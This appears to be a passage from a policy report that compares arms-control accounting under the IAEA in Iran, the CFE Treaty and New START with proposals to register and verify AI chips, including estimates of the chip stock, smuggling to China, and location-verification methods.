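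The length of the gap is probably only part of the explanation. By November 2026 inspectors had been unable to check the enriched uranium for 17 months, and the IAEA was still asking to account for it. The agency has not explained why it considers the uranium record recoverable and the others not, but a likely reason is that it has a figure to start from. If Iran has enriched nothing since the attacks, it can't have more than the 9,874.9 kg it had on 13 June 2025, give or take the errors in the estimate. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said enrichment has stopped because of the damage. Returning inspectors could weigh and sample what they found and compare the total with the June 2025 figure.

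Inspectors have no upper limit for the number of centrifuges because the workshops could keep producing after the monitoring stopped. If the workshops had closed on the day the inspectors left, the last count of rotor tubes would still have been an upper limit. Inspectors also lack an upper limit for heavy water. The IAEA judged from satellite photographs that the heavy water plant was operating until the attacks of June 2025, so the last verified figure, from early 2021, is a poor guide to how much Iran had by then. The gap in the IAEA's records therefore seems to be due more to unobserved production than to durability.

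This explanation is based on one country and five records. The uranium may also be harder to recover than the IAEA hopes, because some of it may be under rubble or have escaped from damaged equipment. If inspectors find 400 kg of the most highly enriched uranium instead of 440.9 kg, Iran could attribute the difference to the bombing, and it might be impossible to disprove that. In Iraq, a similar discrepancy went unresolved for twelve years.

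Centrifuges have two disadvantages of their own as a basis for accounting. A new centrifuge that has never held uranium gives off no radiation and leaves no particles, whereas inspectors can sample and weigh uranium wherever they find it. Hidden centrifuges also do more damage to an agreement the longer they stay hidden. Over ten years, 1,000 missing IR-1s could do 8,000 SWU of work, enough to make more than one significant quantity from natural uranium, while a missing 100 kg of uranium would still be 100 kg.

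## Tanks and missiles counted one by one under the CFE Treaty and New START

Inspectors in Iran kept count of some 20,000 centrifuges. In the 1990s, governments in Europe and North America kept count of about ten times as many weapons. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed on 19 November 1990, limited tanks and four other kinds of heavy weapon between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia in force from 2011 to 2026, limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. These are finished weapons and centrifuges are equipment for making weapons, but both are durable, factory-made machines that inspectors could account for by counting.

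### Five kinds of weapon

The CFE Treaty set the same ceilings for both alliances, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The declared holdings are from the Federation's *Reduction Years*, a chapter of a history of the treaty.

| | Ceiling for each alliance | NATO, November 1990 | Warsaw Pact, November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 |
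| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 |

That is about 201,000 items. No single state could have more than roughly a third of the permitted total, which for tanks meant 13,300.

The definitions relied mostly on features that inspectors could see or measure. A tank, for example, was a tracked armoured vehicle weighing at least 16.5 tonnes, with a gun of at least 75 mm calibre that could turn full circle. Some unarmed vehicles looked like troop carriers but had no room for a squad of soldiers. The ceilings did not cover them, but states had to declare them and open their hatches if inspectors asked.

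Every tank counted equally toward the CFE Treaty's limit, whatever its quality, and armies were free to replace an old T-54 with the newest model. This was tolerable for tanks, but AI chips, like centrifuges, differ too much between models for a count alone to be very informative.

### The yearly list and the inspections

Every 15 December, each state sent all the others a list of its forces as they would stand on 1 January. Under the *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* (Federation of American Scientists), the list gave the name and map coordinates of every brigade, regiment and separately based battalion that held weapons limited by the treaty, and how many of each type it had. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 percent or more, the state had five days to report it. States also reported how many weapons had entered or left service during the year, and how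 many had entered or left the treaty area. Other governments could therefore check that last year's total, plus arrivals, minus departures, equalled this year's total.

Inspectors then compared the list with what they found. The treaty called each unit or storage site open to inspection an "object of verification". States had to accept visits to 20 percent of these objects in the first 120 days, 10 percent a year while they were reducing their forces, and 15 percent a year in the long run. Inspectors could also ask to search an area of up to 65 square kilometres, even if it contained no declared site.

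The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection* shows how the rules kept the host country from staging a visit. Inspectors gave at least 36 hours' notice before arriving in the country, but named the site they wanted to see only 1 to 16 hours after they arrived. Their escorts then normally had nine hours to get them there. At the site, the escorts had to explain any difference between the declared list and the weapons present, and say where absent weapons had gone. If more than 15 percent of a unit's declared weapons were absent, the inspectors could go straight to the place the escorts had named.

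A nine-hour delay leaves little time to hide a column of surplus tanks, and moving them would be conspicuous. But a few people with a lorry could remove a thousand AI chips in that time. An agreement on chips would need a shorter delay, or seals and cameras already in place.

The CFE Treaty restricted the movement of stored weapons. Of the 20,000 tanks each alliance could keep, at most 16,500 could be in active units, and the rest had to stay in storage sites surrounded by a fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates. Apart from a small allowance for repairs, the owner had to give 42 days' notice before taking anything out. A similar rule would suit a warehouse of surplus chips. In Iran, inspectors could not see the comparable stock of spare centrifuges.

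### How a tank left the count

A tank can stay in storage for decades, so the CFE Treaty had to define how a state could stop counting one.

States reduced their tank holdings mainly by destroying tanks. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* required workers to remove the turret, weld or cut the breech, cut through the gun barrel no more than 100 mm from the breech ring, and cut pieces out of both sides of the hull where the drive shafts emerge. Alternatively, they could drop a heavy steel ball on the tank until the hull had cracked in at least three places and the turret in at least one. Poland used the steel ball, while most other states used cutting torches.

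Inspectors could watch the destruction, and the owner could not refuse them. The inspection protocol, published on the Dutch government website Overheid.nl (1993), let them record factory serial numbers or put their own marks on the weapons beforehand, then look for the same numbers or marks on the wreckage. This prevented a state from presenting the same scrap twice. The owner also had to keep a register of serial numbers and dates at each destruction site.

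States could convert only a few models to civilian use, and only for listed purposes, such as use as bulldozers, cranes or fire engines. Each state could convert 150 tanks or 5.7 percent of its own tank limit, whichever was greater, up to a maximum of 750. The negotiators evidently wanted to limit how many converted vehicles could later be refitted with guns. States could also put weapons on static display or use some of them as targets.

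A weapon awaiting export did not count towards the ceilings, provided its owner kept it apart from the army's own equipment and reported the numbers. Once it left the treaty area, it was no longer part of the accounting. This is laxer than the nuclear rule, under which responsibility for exported uranium passes to the receiving state. For transfers within the area, however, the recipient had to count what it received. NATO states transferred 2,450 tanks to allies in this way, 1,994 of them from the United States, according to a further chapter of the history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The donors avoided the cost of destroying the tanks, and the recipients got more modern equipment.

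The treaty also capped weapons that were out of service and awaiting disposal at 1 percent of a state's holdings or 250, whichever was greater. Without this cap, a state could have built up a reserve by declaring that the weapons in it were awaiting disposal. A similar cap would be useful for AI chips, which owners may retire in large batches when a new chip model comes out.

These rules made no provision for weapons lost in battle. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war with each other, wanted credit for tanks destroyed in the fighting but did not get it. The refusal seems harsh, but granting credit would have meant accepting an owner's word that missing weapons no longer existed, as Iraq had asked UNSCOM to do.

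### More than 57,000 items beyond the Urals

The day before the leaders signed the CFE Treaty, delegates exchanged their first lists in Vienna. The Soviet figures were much lower than those Moscow had given in July 1988. American officials told President Bush that the gap was between 20,000 and 40,000 items, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists.

The Soviet army had moved a large part of its equipment east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. *Reduction Years* puts the number at more than 57,000 items, although another chapter of the same history gives more than 50,000. The Soviet Union declared about 71,600 items in Europe, so by the higher figure it had moved about four items for every five it declared. Many units no longer had any weapons limited by the treaty and dropped off the inspection list, which shrank from about 1,500 objects of verification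 to fewer than 1,000.

The move was legal because no state had signed the treaty yet. It was also not entirely secret, since the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had described it in a letter to his American counterpart in October. But the same month, a Soviet ambassador was still telling other delegates to expect 1,600 objects of verification.

The Soviet Union had also transferred some equipment inside the treaty area to its naval infantry, coastal defence units and missile forces, and argued that the treaty did not apply to these organisations. NATO replied that tanks in Europe counted under the treaty regardless of which organisation held them. Several governments suspended ratification.

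In June 1991 Moscow accepted binding limits on the naval and coastal weapons and promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 of the items beyond the Urals, about a quarter of the total. NATO could monitor that work only by satellite. Russia, which inherited the promise, said in late 1995 that it could not afford to meet the deadline at the end of that year. The other states gave it until 2000, as the Federation of American Scientists' chapter on the commitments explains. Russia agreed to leave tanks outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open so that the weather would ruin them. It also had difficulty meeting the new deadline, and the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* describes a stopgap that let it temporarily count up to 2,300 armoured vehicles in place of tanks.

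Any count of movable objects has this weakness if its start date and the area it covers are known in advance. An owner who expects an agreement on AI chips can ship them to a country outside it during the negotiations. Western governments noticed the Soviet transfer partly because they could compare the new figures with those from 1988. For chips, manufacturers' sales records could provide the earlier figures, and negotiators could base the opening inventory on a date before the talks began.

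The treaty area would be harder to copy in an agreement on AI chips. Moving a tank beyond the Urals reduced the risk of a surprise attack in Europe because it put the tank a long rail journey from the front. Distance gives no such protection with chips, since a company can use a data centre on another continent over the internet.

### The end of the CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty did well by its own measures for a long time. In *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, Simonet (2025), a former French arms-control adviser, calls it the largest and most complex conventional arms control agreement in history. He credits it with helping to eliminate more than 72,000 pieces of equipment and enabling more than 5,500 inspections over 20 years.

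The CFE Treaty assumed a political order that no longer existed when it entered into force in 1992, because the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the Soviet Union had broken up. States agreed on an updated version in 1999, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova (SIPRI, *Conventional arms control*). Russia suspended its participation in 2007 (PBS, *NATO freezes Cold War-era treaty after Russia withdraws*) and completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023 (The Moscow Times, 2023). NATO members responded by suspending the treaty. Belgium gave the loss of reciprocity as a central reason in its formal notice (Overheid.nl, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*).

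The counting method still worked, but it could not keep Russia in the CFE Treaty. The other members went on exchanging lists and inspecting each other for more than fifteen years after Russia stopped taking part. Arms Control Today's *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* quotes a comment that the treaty's remaining value lay in those exchanges and inspections, and no longer in its ceilings.

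### A number on every missile

New START covered far fewer objects. Each side could have up to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The two governments kept a shared database of the numbers, types and locations of these items, updated it through notifications and checked it through inspections (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2020).

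Under New START, every missile and bomber had a unique serial number that the owner put on it and entered in the database. The original START treaty of 1991 had required this only for missiles on mobile launchers. The U.S. Department of State's *Notification Protocol* for the 1991 treaty gave each side five days to report most data changes, and New START kept that basic deadline.

Under New START, the United States and Russia reported on each missile from production to elimination. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory at Votkinsk. It then reported the missile's arrival at a base, any later move to another base or a repair plant, and its elimination. By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

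Suppose a state declares ten missiles at each of two bases but has 21 in total. If inspectors only count, the state can cheat by hiding the extra missile at whichever base they visit. With identifiers, the extra missile has either a number that isn't in the database or one that belongs to a missile somewhere else, so inspectors need to see it only once to detect the violation. The CFE Treaty's yearly lists gave quantities without serial numbers, so they didn't allow this check.

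Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Up to ten were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors chose one missile and checked how many warheads it carried. The other eight were at sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage depots and repair plants. New START had only a few dozen sites, whereas 18 inspections would be very few for the hundreds of regiments under the CFE Treaty.

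Under New START, as under the CFE Treaty, a weapon left the count only by an agreed procedure. Part Three of the protocol, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, covers conversion and elimination. A state could eliminate a bomber, for example, by cutting it up and leaving the pieces where satellites could see them. Conversion caused more trouble. The United States stopped counting 56 submarine launch tubes after altering them so that they could not fire missiles, and 41 B-52 bombers after altering them so that they could not carry nuclear weapons. Russia complained for years that it could not confirm the changes were irreversible. The same complaint would be better justified for a software lock that stopped an AI chip from being used for training, because nobody could inspect the lock by looking at the chip.

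New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would respect the limits. It stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. The last full exchange, for September 2022, listed 540 deployed missiles and bombers for Russia and 659 for the United States. After that, the database became steadily less reliable, as the IAEA's centrifuge records had after 2021.

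New START expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way. In late September the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*. In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Putin, Xi and Trump had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is far short of agreeing on a new list of missiles (Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

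### Why 300 checks can be enough

AI accelerators number in the millions, so inspectors could not look at every one as they could at a regiment's tanks. They could look at a random sample. Suppose 1 percent of the chips on a register are missing. The chance that any one randomly chosen chip is where it should be is 99 percent, and the chance that 300 of them all are is:

0.99^300 = about 0.05

So 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. The size of the register hardly matters, since 300 checks are enough for either 100,000 chips or ten million.

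If 1 percent of the chips in a register of ten million were missing, that would be 100,000 chips, enough for five large training clusters of 20,000 each. Inspectors would care more about the number missing than the percentage, and the same number is a smaller percentage of a larger register.

| Missing from a register of ten million | Share | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
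| 100,000 chips | 1% | about 300 |
| 20,000 chips | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| 1,000 chips | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Fifteen hundred checks a year still seems feasible, but thirty thousand would be a lot of work unless the chips could report their identity and location electronically in a way inspectors trusted.

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose individual chips from the whole register. Visiting one data centre and checking 300 chips there would be much cheaper but would reveal nothing about the other data centres. CFE inspectors sampled whole units. If a state had 1,000 units and was cheating at ten of them, inspecting 150 units at random would have had about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. If all the cheating was at one unit, the chance would have been 15 percent.

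Honest mistakes would also cause false alarms. If one entry in 200 is wrong because of a typing error or an unrecorded repair, a sample of 300 has a 78 percent chance of including at least one such entry. The register would have to be far more accurate than the chemical trade declarations, in which most large transfers don't match. Sampling the register also can't find chips that were never on it. To find those, inspectors would need something like the CFE Treaty's area searches, or would have to come across an unregistered serial number by chance.

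### From tanks to chips

Serial numbers, yearly exchanges of lists, random checks and a set procedure for retiring items should work for AI chips too. Serial numbers might work better for chips than they did for tanks, because registration could start at the few factories that make advanced chips. New START is the better model for this because it required notice when a missile left the factory, whereas the CFE Treaty exempted weapons still in manufacture.

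Ownership would be a bigger change, because most AI chips belong to companies, while almost all the weapons under both treaties belonged to governments. Those governments had signed the treaties and could order a regiment to open its garages. A government would need laws to make companies report their chips, and the yearly list would reveal to competitors how much computing each company had and where.

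Tanks and missiles also have hardly any civilian use. A state that had to cut up 5,000 tanks lost military strength and paid for the work, but its economy was no worse off. Destroying AI chips would mean giving up income, so owners would push for conversion and storage, the options that leave the most room for dispute. Unless the agreement limited possession itself, inspectors who found an undeclared AI chip would also have to ask what it was for, which they did not have to do with a tank.

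The access rules also depended on size. CFE escorts could refuse to let inspectors enter a room if its only doors were for people and no more than two metres wide, or open any container with a side shorter than two metres. This was a sensible way to protect military secrets, because a tank would not fit through those doors or in those containers. A server with eight H100s is less than a metre long, so escorts applying the same rules could have kept inspectors from seeing one.

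## The world's stock of AI accelerators and the trade in them

When the members of the CFE Treaty exchanged their first lists in 1990, each government knew how many tanks its own army had. Governments negotiating an agreement on AI accelerators would start with less information, because companies own most of the chips and the United States, where most of them are, has no central register. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many chips manufacturers have sold and who bought them.

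Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use these figures in *How to Catch a GPU* to ask how much could be missing from an opening inventory, the stock declared when an agreement begins. They start from 20.2 million chips worldwide.

| | Million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 | 17% |
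| Total | 20.2 | 100% |
| Of the total, in data centres Epoch AI has located | about 3 | 15% |

The "other" row includes both smaller companies that Epoch AI can identify and owners nobody has identified. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the untraced stock, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They don't derive that figure, but it indicates the scale, and a million H100s would fill fifty clusters of 20,000.

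Only 15 percent of the world's AI accelerators have a publicly known location, partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites. Owners know where their chips are, so honest declarations would raise the figure quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, so their equipment lists would cover most of the inventory.

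An agreement would have to specify who declares the chips, because the owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes those chips to the cloud companies. Some data centres also have joint owners. If the owner and the renter both declared the same chips, the register would count them twice, and if each left the declaration to the other, the register would omit them.

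The evidence behind these estimates is mostly financial. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures starts from Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its sales estimates an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and leaves out smaller manufacturers. The figures also exclude unsold chips in Nvidia's warehouses. They are too rough to serve as an opening inventory, but inspectors could use them to test owners' declarations, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's import records.

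### Chips or H100-equivalents?

Koopmanschap and Barten call the 20.2 million "chips", but the number is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI also puts Chinese companies' share of computing power at just over 5 percent, and 1.12 million is 5.5 percent of 20.2 million.

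Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work, by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, though an inspector checking serial numbers would count one million chips.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts physical chips. Using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, it projected that the United States would have 14.3 million accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. (It also gives 4.8 million for China, but the components it lists add up to 4.6 million.) By this count China has about a quarter of the two countries' combined chips, while Epoch AI estimates that it has a twentieth of the world's computing power.

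Much of the difference is due to slow chips. The CSIS total for China includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. Epoch AI estimates that the H20s China imported before the US restricted them in April 2025 were worth only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. The two figures cover different periods, so their ratio does not give the speed of an H20, but they show that a chip count can differ greatly from a measure of capacity. Negotiators would need both measures. The register has to list chips because inspectors can find them, but a ceiling on the number of chips would treat an H20 as equal to a far faster model.

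Peak speed is also an imperfect unit because a chip's memory and its links to other chips affect how quickly it can run a trained model. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured by 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. A ceiling in H100-equivalents would therefore have missed much of the growth in inference capacity.

### How long a chip lasts

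Few chips seem to break. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year, or roughly five chips. If that rate stayed constant, 97 percent would still be working after six years. The fleet was small, though, and chips may fail more often as they age or in data centres that work them harder.

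Owners usually stop using chips well before then. In the *Methodology* for its sales figures, Epoch AI gives a typical lifespan of three to six years. It acknowledges that the exact figure is controversial, and thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. For accounting purposes, "durable" therefore means at least three to six years of commercial use with very few failures, followed by an unknown period in which the chip still works.

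Even a low failure rate produces a lot of paperwork:

20.2 million × 0.45% = about 91,000 H100-equivalents a year

Honest owners could report that much as broken every year, which would let a dishonest owner hide the loss of a whole cluster among the reports. Under the 2015 deal with Iran, an inspector had to confirm each broken centrifuge. The same rule for chips would require about 250 confirmations a day if all the broken chips were H100s. An agreement might instead require owners to send broken chips to a few collection points, where inspectors could check them in batches.

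Few chips are being retired yet because far fewer were sold a few years ago. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold three years ago amount to about 6 percent of this year's sales, and those sold six years ago to less than half a percent. Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its totals for this reason. But an agreement that capped production would soon face many more retirements. Chips sold in 2025 and 2026 would reach the end of their usual working lives between about 2028 and 2032, and millions of them could leave service in a single year.

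Older chips can still sell. Epoch AI estimates that the A100, released in 2020, made up about 17 percent of the chips smuggled into China in 2024. Smuggled chips can also sell for more than the manufacturer charges. One broker's 4,800 chips sold for about $230 million, when the manufacturer would have charged about $180 million. Buyers who cannot get chips legally have an incentive to buy those that other companies retire, which is another reason to keep old chips on the register.

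### What growth does to an unregistered stock

Epoch AI reported in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the total stock grows at the same rate, and an agreement registers every new chip but none of the existing ones. After t years, the unregistered share is:

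1 ÷ 2.5^t

| Years after the start | Total stock (million H100-equivalents) | Unregistered | Unregistered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 2 | 125 | 20 | 16% |
| 3 | 313 | 20 | 6% |

Sales and stock have recently grown at nearly the same rate, though they don't have to. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity reported in November 2026 is even closer to the assumption.

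The third column of the table doesn't change. If one owner could run together the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be unaccounted for, at 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40 percent use, they would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in just under three days. Three years later, their share of the world's stock would have fallen from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent, but the run would take the same time.

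Whether the falling share helps depends on the agreement's purpose. If two rivals mainly want to stop each other from getting ahead, a hidden stock matters less as the declared stocks grow. If they want to prevent anyone from training a model above a fixed size, growth in the declared stock does not help. Under an agreement that halted chip production, the unregistered share would stay about where it was on the first day.

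The growth of the stock is a reason to start the register early. If manufacturers began recording every new chip two years before an agreement took effect, the register would already cover 84 percent of the stock on the agreement's first day. During those two years, the register would require access only to factories and their shipping records, not to existing data centres. A delay would leave many more chips unregistered. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. These were equivalent to 2 million H100s, or about a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

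### The books behind American export controls

The closest thing to a practical test of chip tracking is the United States' effort, since October 2022, to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the export licences and investigates violations. The rules change often. In November 2026 the department issued a rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

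A chip can change hands several times before it reaches a data centre. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro. Others buy from the many small resellers around the world that are supplied by a few large distributors. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they knew the reseller meant to divert them. Foreign resellers are liable under American law, but investigators may need another government's help to see their records.

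BIS has no running inventory of exported chips. Its licence applications and export filings record what companies have shipped over time, but not what each site has now. In the terms of the nuclear equation, BIS has some of the receipts but no closing stock. Foreign data centres with a special approved status are an exception, as they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) proposed a wider requirement to notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

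Press reports on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, contain enough figures for a rough balance. According to the reporting that Epoch AI cites, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued servers at its sites equivalent to some 86,000:

136,000 received − 86,000 found = 50,000 not found

Some of the missing chips might have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none went to China. A treaty inspector could have asked to see the rest. BIS can also make checks abroad, but it is short of money and its technology is outdated. Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million budget requested for 2027 would not fully make up the shortfall.

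### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. Since many were newer models, they were equivalent to about 660,000 H100s. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips without naming its source. The estimate is probably Epoch AI's, although an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, or 378,000 chips.

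Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first began by adding up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced these figures for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, then increased them to account for undetected smuggling. The increase depends on the detection rate, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, so each chip in a known case could represent between 1.25 and 10 smuggled chips. Epoch AI's middle assumption is 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

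Epoch AI based its other estimate on the black market inside China. It multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, and blending the two methods gave the final estimate of 660,000.

CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 169,000. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI based part of its resale model on CNAS's, and ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure. The investigators all extrapolate from much the same court cases and news reports.

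Direct evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, those shipments would contain around 440 chips, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS searched only some of the records and counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so its findings don't refute Epoch AI's estimate, but they do show how little an outsider can confirm from paperwork.

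By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, but roughly a third of China's. Adding the smuggled 660,000 to the 1.12 million that Chinese companies acquired openly raises China's share of the world total from under 6 to about 9 percent. A separate Epoch AI estimate from customs records puts China's share at about 10 percent since 2022. The two estimates are encouragingly close, but they cover different periods and the match may be partly luck.

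Inspectors expect an error of about 1 percent at a plutonium plant, whereas the upper end of the range for smuggled chips is more than five times the lower end. But the smugglers faced a system with no factory register and no inventory of exported chips, so these losses are weak evidence of how well a proper register would work.

### Checking where a chip is

Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of checking a chip's location, according to Tavenner's interview with one of them, Jacob Feldgoise. They assessed whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several forms of electronic geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and "ping" checks met all four criteria.

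In a ping check, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies using a secret key that identifies it. The time this takes sets an upper limit on the distance, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. For a reply that arrives after 4 milliseconds:

300 km × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km

A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur quickly enough cannot be in China. Signals on ordinary networks travel slower than light, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from the speed of light. An owner can add delay to make a chip seem further away, which hides its position but doesn't prove that it is where it should be. A regulator therefore has to treat a slow answer or no answer as a reason to investigate. Calculating distances from normal network speeds leaves more room for cheating, because an owner with unusually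 fast private lines could make a distant chip seem close.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software for pinging chips would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is about a third of what UNSCOM spent annually in Iraq. The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The simulations compared cost-effectiveness, so pings could still miss most of the diverted chips. Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

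One limitation of location pings is that a chip cannot respond to them while it is in a crate. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smuggling typically happens in transit, often after a shell company has legally imported the chips into a third country. Pings would not show the diversion as it happened. They could later show that a chip had never responded from its intended data centre, but only if a register listed the chip and the date by which it should be running.

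The check also relies on the secret key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by its physical peculiarities, and their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests. This is promising, but a register would have to tell millions of chips apart.

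Avellar and Grunewald, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), list ten methods that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. They rated the methods using their own judgement rather than test results.

| What it checks | Method | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Export documents | Low |
| Location | On-site inspections | High |
| Location | Fixed cameras or guided video tours | Medium |
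| Location | Random return requests | High |
| Location | Ping checks | High |
| Owner or user | Stricter customer checks, and audits of them | Medium |
| Use | Comparing the declared use with the customer's business | Low |
| Use | Audits of the capacity cloud companies provide | Medium |

In a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. The burden on honest owners would be modest, since data centres already swap out faulty chips and BIS could lend a replacement. The method also works for chips in storage, which pings cannot reach.

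Avellar and Grunewald of IAPS rate this method as highly effective, but the CSET researchers found that mail-in inspections, which seem to be much the same idea, were not secure enough. The method's effectiveness probably depends on how well embassy staff could confirm that a chip was genuine. Avellar and Grunewald recommend training and secure storage. For on-site inspections they suggest switching a chip on and testing its secret key, which embassies could presumably do too. Every form of inspection has to allow for dishonest hosts, and American prosecutors alleged in a 2026 indictment that people smuggling servers to China had deceived inspectors. BIS would also need a central register to choose the serial numbers from.

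None of the methods for checking users or uses is rated highly. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location wouldn't show which. This is a fair objection to relying on location alone. But smuggling is about where chips go, and an inspector who doesn't know where a chip is has little chance of finding out what it does.

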